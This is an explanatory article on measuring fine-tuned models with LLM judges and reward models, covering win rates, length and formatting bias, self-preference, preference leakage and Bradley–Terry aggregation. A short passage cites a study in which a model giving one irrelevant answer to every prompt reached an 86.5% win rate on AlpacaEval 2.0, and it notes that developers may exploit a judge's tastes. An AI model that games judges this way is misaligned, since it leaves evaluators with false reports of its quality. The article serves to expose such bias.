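To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. As Lambert explains, training it on pairs of answers usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a positive strength p and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward score, gives:

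P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make this probability as high as possible for the answers people chose. If the new apology scores 2.0 and the old one 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person would prefer the new apology. Equal scores give 50%, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

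The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would still give 69%. Training doesn't fix where zero lies, so a score of −3 may belong to an excellent answer and a score of 5 to a poor one. A company can't use an average score above zero as its standard for releasing a model unless it has first checked which scores correspond to acceptable answers.

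Because reward scores have no fixed zero, it is also risky to compare them across different prompts. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 3 to the score of every answer about deliveries and nothing to answers about refunds, and still fit the training data equally well. Subtracting two scores on the same prompt cancels any such constant, but it doesn't cancel when the new model's average comes from one set of prompts and the old model's from another.

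The table shows how the scorers might treat the two apologies. The evaluator could also record only which answer scored higher, which would turn the reward model's 0.69 into a full win.

| Scorer | Result for the new and old apologies | Per-prompt score | Can the order change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge, verdicts only | One win each | 0.5 | Yes, so the judge sees both orders |
| Pairwise judge, probabilities | New apology preferred with 80% and then 45% | 0.625 | Yes, so the evaluator averages both orders |
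| Separate marks out of 10 | 8 and 8 | 0.5 (difference of 0) | No |
| Reward model | 2.0 and 1.2 | 0.69 (difference of 0.8) | No |

### When the scorers disagree

A judge's pairwise verdicts often differ from the marks it gives the same answers separately. Feng and colleagues had each judge mark every answer twice, averaged the two marks, and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. On easy pairs, the two methods agreed 78% of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On hard pairs, agreement fell to 42% and 33%. Ties probably explain much of the low agreement on hard pairs, because two methods that always picked a winner at random would still agree half the time.

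Agreement between marks and verdicts also depended on the subject of the question. On easy pairs about safety, Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks and verdicts agreed only 34% of the time. A company testing whether its new model handles dangerous requests better could get different answers from the same judge depending on whether it used marks or verdicts.

Feng and colleagues argue that the methods disagree because a judge has no well-calibrated scale for assigning marks, whereas a second answer gives it something concrete to compare against. That is plausible, and a direct comparison can also expose an error the judge would otherwise have missed, such as a wrong delivery date when the other answer gives a different one. But their experiment shows only that the methods differ, not that pairwise verdicts are closer to human preferences.

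A judge can agree with human choices about as often when it scores each answer separately as when it sees both together. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time when it saw both proposals and 58% when it scored each separately, a difference of about two of the test's 92 pairs.

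Pairwise judging still seems better for comparing two similar models, provided the evaluator judges each pair in both orders, because separate marks will often be too coarse to distinguish the answers. Separate marks make more sense with many models or when the company also wants to know whether the answers are good enough. A reward model is a third option, particularly for scoring very large numbers of answers. Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to do worse than existing reward models on tests designed for reward models, but those tests may suit reward models better than a company's own prompts would. Reward models also give no reasons for their scores.

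### AutoSxS, a commercial version

Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* describes AutoSxS (short for "automatic side-by-side"), a ready-made service for this kind of test. One of its examples compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model, much as the customer-service company would. AutoSxS can generate the two models' answers itself or accept answers the user has already collected, so it can evaluate models from any developer. Google calls the judge the *autorater*.

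For each example, the autorater gives its choice, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The choice is Model A, Model B or Error, with no option for a tie. Error means that a fault prevented a decision. AutoSxS then reports the percentage of examples that each model won. The documentation doesn't mention repeating each comparison with the answers swapped, but a user who has saved the answers can run the service again with the models swapped and count how often the preferred answer changes.

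AutoSxS covers only summarization and question answering, with a limit of 4,096 input tokens for each. Google sets the criteria. For summaries, the autorater considers whether the answer follows instructions, sticks to the supplied text, captures the key details and is suitably brief. Users can describe the task but can't rewrite the autorater's instructions, so a company that wanted to penalize answers offering unauthorized refunds would have to put that rule in the task description, with no guarantee that the autorater would apply it. Google recommends about 100 examples and says the benefit of adding more tends to shrink beyond 400.

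Google describes the autorater as comparable to human raters, and users can check this on their own data by supplying human choices. Suppose people and the autorater judge the same 100 examples. Both prefer Model A on 50 and Model B on 25. Only the autorater prefers A on another 15, and only the people prefer A on the remaining 10. The autorater agrees with people 75% of the time and gives Model A a win rate of 65%, while people give it 60%.

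Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If the autorater and the people had chosen A at random with those frequencies, they would have agreed on 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 53% of examples. *Cohen's kappa*, one of the measures that AutoSxS reports, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale in Google Cloud's documentation, 0.47 is moderate agreement. AutoSxS also reports how often each kind of disagreement occurred, which matters because a judge that errs more often in one model's favor will distort the win rate.

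### How well judges agree with people

The most quoted figure is still the 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench in 2023. It excludes ties and inconsistent verdicts, which removes many of the hardest cases. Human annotators often disagree with each other too. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates between them of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, with ties included in the MT-Bench figure.

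Feng and colleagues also tested the consistency of 20 graduate students by giving the two orders of each pair to different students. The students' verdicts conflicted on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent, at 7% and 25%, though a consistent judge can still prefer the wrong answers. The comparison is also a little unfair to the students, because their figures include disagreement between two people as well as any effect of order.

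Later tests used harder questions and relied less on opinion. JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in 2024, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, did only slightly better than guessing. In most of RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, a scorer must find the one good answer among four. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. Today's judges are much better at such problems, but the drop shows how much an agreement figure depends on the difficulty of the pairs.

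A judge's consistency appears to be a fairly good guide to its accuracy on this kind of test. Feng and colleagues compared 13 judges on 599 questions with RewardBench 2 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between a judge's rate of inconsistent verdicts and its error rate. A company without human labels could therefore choose between judges by comparing how often their verdicts are inconsistent, though 13 judges is a small sample and the correlation may be weaker for matters of taste.

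Agreement tends to be lower on specialist work. Zarei and colleagues cite Szymanski and colleagues (2025), who found that judges agree with experts only about two thirds of the time on such tasks. In the Zarei study, the four judges produced similar overall rankings of the summarizing models but often disagreed about individual pairs, with a kappa between 0.29 and 0.52. A judge may therefore be reliable enough to rank models but not to show which answers got worse.

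TASTE is a much harder test of judgment. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Swapping the order of the proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

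Baig and colleagues estimate human performance at 77%. They took each proposal's score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the one who supplied the label, and checked whether those scores implied the same preference as the label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. With only 92 pairs in total, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

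One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. In the first round, the researchers spent 90 minutes on each group of 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. Their labels may therefore reflect quick impressions more than careful judgments, and a model could disagree with them for good reasons.

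Fable 5 did much better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. If the two percentages come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Comparisons of a fine-tuned model with its base use this same-question format. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

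Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. Choosing the better apology for a late parcel is surely easier than predicting which research will prove useful. But judging legal or technical advice may be closer to the harder task, so a company whose assistant gives such advice should have its own experts label some pairs before it relies on the judge for the rest.

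## Why a judge may prefer the fine-tuned model for reasons other than quality

Suppose the company's fine-tuned assistant writes longer replies than its base model, breaks them into bullet points and opens each with a warm sentence, but customers find the two models' replies equally useful. If the judge picks the bulleted reply on 20% of the prompts because of its layout and splits the other 80% evenly, the fine-tuned model's win rate is 60%. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove this bias, because the reply has bullets in either position. Adding prompts doesn't remove it either. Random errors mostly cancel out over 1,000 prompts, but an error that always favors the same model doesn't shrink, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain.

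A judge's stylistic preferences may affect a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base more than one between unrelated models. Unrelated models usually differ in knowledge and skill as well as style, and the judge's preferences can partly cancel out if, for example, one model uses more lists and the other writes longer answers. A fine-tuned model shares most of its knowledge with its base, and Lin and colleagues found that the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 differed mostly in words of style or caution. Fine-tuning also tends to shift length, layout and tone together toward the style of the training examples, which often come from a polished assistant much like the judge. The judge's preferences may then all favor the same model on nearly every prompt.

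### Longer answers

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* shows how much length alone can change a win rate. It compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers on AlpacaEval with answers the same model gave when prompted to change their length, and GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. One prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and the other asked for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% against the ordinary ones, and the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%. Fine-tuning that only made replies longer could therefore produce a win rate of 64%.

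Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more detail, so a judge's preference for them doesn't by itself show a bias toward length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length and content separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time. On the padded pairs, where an unbiased judge would declare a tie, they disagreed about whether padding made an answer better or worse.

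Soumik also gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and one in plain prose. The table shows the win rate of the padded or formatted version, calculated from the reported bias scores with each tie counted as half a win. An unbiased judge would give 50% in both columns.

| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
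| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, and people's padding may look different. These judges are at least a generation old, but newer ones still seem to reward length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to doctors' questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. This is a correlation, and the longer answers may have been more complete. A company can test its own judge cheaply by padding 50 of the base model's replies and having the judge compare them with the originals.

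### The length-controlled win rate

The correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length. It uses a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict from several factors at once. For a fine-tuned model m, a baseline b and a prompt x:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50%.

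The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the overall difference in strength between the two models, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

In the length term, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function limits the result to between −1 and 1, so the tenth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The regression estimates φ, which measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length.

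In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and each ψ measures how much a model's results depend on that difficulty. This term accounts for some of the variation between prompts and makes the other estimates more precise.

After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages over the prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

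Suppose the instruction term for a prompt is zero, the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the new reply is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The predicted chance of a win is σ(0.2 + 0.61), or 69%, before the correction and σ(0.2), or 55%, after the correction removes the length term.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 55% into 45%.

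In the 2024 tests, the correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across the concise and detailed prompts from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain that rise (p = 0.07). The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. A DPO-trained version of Mistral, which wrote the longest answers of the top 15 models, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Such falls would be expected if developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, perhaps unintentionally.

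AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of each prompt from the results of more than 120 models. A company with only two models doesn't have those results, but it can drop the instruction term and accept a less precise estimate.

The second and more serious difficulty arises when the new replies are longer on every prompt. If they are 60 to 100 words longer, with a standard deviation of 10 words, ΔL / s is between 6 and 10, and its tanh is almost exactly 1 every time. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression can't distinguish it from the model term. AlpacaEval's version also penalizes large values of φ, to stop developers from gaming the correction by shortening their weak answers, so it would attribute most of the length effect to the model.

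The length-balanced win rate, a simpler correction, has the same weakness. It averages the win rate on prompts where the new model's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter, so it works poorly when the new model's answers are almost always longer. The company needs some pairs in which the lengths match or the base model's answer is longer, and it can get them by asking both models for answers of several set lengths.

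### When extra length is an improvement

A longer apology may be better because it says when the parcel will arrive. The regression adjusts for that sentence's length just as it would for padding, so the length-controlled win rate takes away some credit that the fine-tuned model has earned. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* acknowledges that it assumes an evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. Its comparison with Chatbot Arena doesn't show whether the adjustment is right, because the Arena's visitors may like long answers too.

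Correcting for length can also unfairly favor a base model that has only been pretrained. If the judge penalizes the model's rambling, the regression will show that longer answers tend to lose, and setting the length difference to zero will remove a penalty the model deserved. A stopping rule avoids this by cutting off the rambling before the judge sees the answer.

The corrected and uncorrected win rates are more informative together. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of Lu and colleagues' Gemma over its supervised checkpoint from 79% to 63%. The model was ahead either way, but 16 points of its win rate depended on whether its extra words were useful. People could settle that by reading a few dozen pairs in which the longer answer won.

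### Layout, tone and language

Layout had a larger effect than padding on four of Soumik's five judges. Some of this effect could reflect a real advantage, since bullets can make instructions easier to follow. But when two people judged 30 of the same pairs, they chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap between the two people and those four judges is wide.

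*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether such preferences can make a judge choose a worse answer. The researchers had a model rewrite pairs of answers that people had judged, adding an attractive feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. The table shows the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong.

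| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | 11% | 22% | 6% |
| o4-mini (prompted) | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (fine-tuned to judge) | 51% | 53% | 68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 16% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38% | 35% | 21% |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, so a company that chose between them by accuracy alone would have missed a large difference in bias. Some of the reversals are probably noise, since across all the features tested, 288 of the Skywork model's correct verdicts became wrong and 243 of its wrong ones became correct.

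The most direct remedy is to convert both answers to plain text before judging, as Soumik recommends, though the study didn't measure how well this works. Converting the answers also hides any real benefit of good layout, so the evaluator should first check what users see. Bullets and bold type make the replies worse if the company's chat window displays markdown as raw asterisks.

Having the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict helped somewhat. Markdown's win rate over the same content in plain prose, the measure used in the first table, fell from 88% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 84% to about 75% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's accuracy also rose from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

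A more elaborate strategy, which combined reasoning, a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders, was less dependable. It raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, but slightly increased Claude's preference for markdown. On LLMBar, it cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes such losses to counting conflicting verdicts as ties, which discards correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better. No strategy reduced every judge's preference for longer answers.

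Fine-tuning can also change the language an assistant replies in. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judges one English answer and one in another language, and found that most judges favored the English answer when the question was in English. If a company trains its assistant on English replies, the judge may therefore favor the assistant's replies to Spanish-speaking customers because they are in English.

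### A judge's own answers

Judges often favor answers they wrote themselves, a tendency known as *self-preference*. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries, and each model's preference for its own work changed roughly in proportion. They suspected that recognition caused the preference, but said the correlation didn't prove it.

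A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it doesn't know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own answer, then replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same opponent. If the judge was equally likely to choose the replacement, its original choice hadn't depended on who wrote the answer.

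Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied widely between judges. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answers about half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often. Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than it chose other models' worse answers.

The 2024 and 2025 models in that study may not represent today's judges. Ansari and colleagues used newer models and a different control, holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This measure doesn't reward a model for writing better answers,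 because all eight judges see the same text.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7, near the middle of the list. A plain win rate would have been misleading here, because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the other models' answers, but the other judges also ranked them first overall.

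The smaller differences may have causes other than self-preference. Qwen's answers were usually near the bottom of the list, and a judge that ranks somewhat at random will move any weak answer toward the middle, including its own. That can't explain Sol's result, since its answers were already near the middle. Sol's medical judgment might be unusual but sound, and the doctors' review that could test this is still incomplete.

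Self-preference persists when judges aren't told which model wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues gave judges this information, self-preference fell slightly, by about 0.09 places. When they removed the scoring criteria, it was still 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that self-preference persists when judges follow detailed criteria.

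Self-preference may come from style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. When the models judged these selections without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little. On every criterion, those two put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring points of the scale. Calling a selection "your own" rather than "another language model's" still raised its scores by about 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who made it. Ansari and colleagues' labels may have had so little effect because they were model names, which a judge may not connect with itself. An evaluator should remove both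 kinds of label anyway, since doing so has no downside.

Self-preference can favor either the fine-tuned model or its base. If the base model is also the judge, it may prefer its own style. Panickssery and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind. Their judges gave summaries from fine-tuned models an average preference of 0.46 against summaries from the original models, where 0.5 would be neutral. The fine-tuning trained the models to recognize their own writing rather than to summarize better, but the result shows that judges don't automatically prefer the model with more training.

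The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different family than either model. Using another model from the same family isn't enough, since judges in the medical study ranked their family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. A panel of judges from several families also helps. Averaging the rankings of all eight judges reduced the effect of Sol's self-preference on its own rank from 2.94 places to 0.37.

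### When the judge helped write the training data

Developers often fine-tune a small model (the student) on answers written by a larger one (the teacher), then use the teacher as the judge. The student picks up the teacher's habits of style and layout, and the teacher rewards those habits when it judges. Li, Sun and colleagues call this bias "preference leakage" in their 2025 paper of the same name. Another judge can have the same bias if it learned from the teacher, taught it, or belongs to the same model family.

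Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the pretrained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers judged the resulting students against one another. For each pair of students, the leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across the two students' teachers.

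For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two judges' win rates for a student averaged 50%, this score would mean that its own teacher gave it a 62% win rate and the other teacher gave it 38%. The next table gives the scores for the same pair of teachers when the judge was less closely related to them.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score | Related judge's win rate, if the two judges average 50% |
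|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% | 60–61% |
| Same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% | 51% |

The figure in the last row may be low partly because GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 are weaker judges, whose noisier verdicts would hide some of the bias. Leakage also depends on the teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, it was close to zero for both Mistral and Qwen, perhaps because the two teachers favor similar habits.

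The bias increased with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold, and was larger for smaller students. A comparison with the base model could be affected more than these comparisons between students, because each student had learned some teacher's polished style, whereas a pretrained-only base model has learned none.

Leakage doesn't seem to depend on a judge recognizing its student's answers. The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. Yet a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain habits that a judge could reward. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead cut it to 9.8%.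 The score for the Llama and Gemini students fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either method.

Li and colleagues tested four other remedies on human-labelled pairs they had collected, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output or otherwise related to it, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored the related model than wrongly favored its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.3 with a modified prompt, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

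Choosing an unrelated judge is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Jansen, for example, had a Gemini model compare the Qwen models. A company that buys training data, or starts from a model someone else has already tuned, may not know which models wrote the examples. It can instead compare the verdicts of judges from two or three developers. If one judge gives the fine-tuned model a much higher win rate than the others do, shared origin is a likely reason.

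### Training and testing with the same scorer

The circularity is more direct when a developer trains a model to raise its score from a particular scorer and then reports that score as the result. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for length. Training raises the fine-tuned model's average score by 1.0 point, of which 0.3 comes from better answers and 0.7 from longer ones. The same reward model then predicts a win rate of σ(1.0), or 73%. A scorer that ignored length would predict σ(0.3), or 57%. Because quality and length both raise the score, training doesn't favor quality over length, and a reader can't tell from the 73% how much each contributed.

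Li and colleagues found that judges slightly favored models trained on their choices. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between two answers to each prompt. When the same two judges compared the resulting models, the leakage score, which measures how much judges favor the models they helped train, was 5.2%. This is equivalent to a model winning about 53% of comparisons under its own judge and 47% under the other. Training on answers written by the judge produced a much higher score of 23.6%, probably because writing answers passes on more of the judge's style than choosing between them. Training that repeatedly generates new answers and adjusts the model to the judge's scores has many more chances to exploit the judge's errors.

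Using the judge to choose between versions of a model can inflate the win rate, even if the judge wasn't used in training. Suppose a company produces 20 versions, all exactly as good as the base model, and tests each on 100 prompts. By luck alone, the highest win rate would be about 59%. Choosing the version with the highest win rate also tends to favor versions that suit the judge's tastes. Testing the chosen version on new prompts removes the effect of luck, but removing the effect of the judge's tastes requires a different judge or human evaluators.

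Even a corrected win rate can be meaningless if a developer deliberately exploits the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a model giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Reading a few of the model's answers would have revealed the problem.

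## From scores on single prompts to an overall result

The company now has 100 per-prompt scores and needs one result from them. The usual choice is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + ties / 2) / number of prompts

If each tie counts as half a win, a fine-tuned model with 58 wins, 12 ties and 30 losses against its base model has a win rate of (58 + 6) / 100, or 64%. If the per-prompt scores are probabilities, or averages over the two answer orders, the win rate is their mean.

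A judge or reward model that scores each answer separately allows a second summary:

mean score difference = sum of (new answer's score − old answer's score) / number of prompts

The mean score difference takes account of how large each gain or loss was, which the win rate ignores.

### When the two summaries disagree

Suppose a judge marks both versions of the assistant out of 10. The new version scores one mark higher on 60 prompts and the same on 30. On the other 10, it promises refunds that customers can't have and scores seven marks lower. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (60 + 15) / 100, or 75%, but its mean score difference is (60 − 70) / 100, or −0.1 marks.

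*Better than Average* (2021) discusses the mean, the median and the Bradley–Terry model as ways to combine scores. The median difference here is +1. When only two systems are compared, each one's Bradley–Terry strength in that paper is the number of test items on which it scores higher, so a seven-mark loss counts no more than a one-mark loss. Turning reward scores into probabilities also reduces the effect of large losses. If the marks above were reward scores, each gain would become a 73% chance of winning and each large loss a 0.1% chance, and the average chance would be 59%.

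The mean has a weakness too. It treats a seven-mark loss as exactly seven times as bad as a one-mark loss, but scores from judges and reward models may not scale that way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. In this example, a seven-mark loss would count about twice as much as a one-mark gain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated by simulation that detecting a small lead takes 930 prompts with the Wilcoxon test and 1,143 with a test that uses only wins and losses. Neither test would reveal the false promises, so the company should list its largest losses separately.

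### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to compare single answers. The same formula can compare whole models, with one strength b for each:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

To convert a win probability p back into a difference in strength, take the logarithm of the odds:

b_i − b_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

With two models, the formula only restates the win rate, so a 64% win rate becomes a difference of 0.58. It is more useful with three or more models, because the odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. The odds that A beats C are then 7 to 2, or 78%.

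Software searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With these strengths, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so the software has to hold one model's strength constant, usually at zero. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

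### Fifteen comparisons of Qwen3.5 models

Jansen's experiment with Qwen3.5 used both win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths. Besides the five same-size comparisons, Jansen compared each fine-tuned model with every larger base model, using the same 100 questions and the same judge. The table shows the fine-tuned model's wins out of 100.

| Fine-tuned model | Against 27B base | Against 9B base | Against 4B base | Against 2B base | Against 0.8B base |
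|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 61 | – | – | – | – |
| 9B | 53 | 79 | – | – | – |
| 4B | 49 | 81 | 82 | – | – |
| 2B | 35 | 62 | 66 | 87 | – |
| 0.8B | 12 | 31 | 26 | 71 | 98 |

The fine-tuned 4B model easily beat a base model more than twice its size and was about level with the 27B base model. The fine-tuned 0.8B model beat the 2B base model but clearly lost to the larger ones.

Models could win without correctly applying the method Jansen taught them. The method is to multiply each option's scores by the weights of the criteria, add up the results and recommend the option with the highest total. The fine-tuned 0.8B model did this correctly on only 2 of the 100 questions, yet the judge preferred its answers on 98. The fine-tuned 27B model did it correctly on 95 questions and won on 61. The smallest base model may have given very poor answers, or the judge may have preferred structured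 analyses and not checked the arithmetic.

Jansen then fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to all 15 results. The fine-tuned 27B model came first with 6.435, and its base model scored 5.988. Converting these back gives:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6.435 − 5.988))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.447)) = 0.61

The fit's prediction for the fine-tuned 27B model matches the original 61 wins out of 100, because that model had only one opponent. For models with several opponents, the fit smooths the results a little. For example, it gives the fine-tuned 4B model a 53% chance of beating the 27B base model, compared with the observed 49%. All 15 predictions are within five points of the actual count.

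Jansen doesn't mention showing the judge both answer orders, correcting for length, allowing ties or checking any verdicts against human choices. These omissions matter most for the 61% result. As in the earlier example, always putting the fine-tuned model's answer first could give that model a 62% win rate over an equally good one. Longer answers could also have raised the win rate, since Jansen trained these models to follow their analysis with a fuller explanation. An order effect that large couldn't account for the 79 or more wins at the smaller sizes.

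### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the ranks

Jansen's 95% interval for strength is 4.9 to 7.9 for the fine-tuned 27B model and 4.5 to 7.4 for its base model. The intervals overlap so much that a reader might think the study couldn't tell the models apart.

But each interval measures a model's distance from the 0.8B base model, whose strength Jansen fixed at zero. That model had only one opponent and lost to it 98 to 2. The standard error of a difference in strength from one match is √(1/wins + 1/losses), here √(1/98 + 1/2) = 0.71, so the two models are 3.9 ± 1.4 apart. Every other model's distance from zero depends on this match, so every interval includes the same large error. If the base model had won three times instead of twice, all nine other strengths would have fallen by about 0.4, but their order would have stayed the same.

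This shared error cancels when one strong model is compared directly with another. The 61–39 result between the two 27B models gives a difference of 0.45 ± 0.40. That interval, 0.05 to 0.85, corresponds to a 51% to 70% chance of winning, so it excludes a tie.

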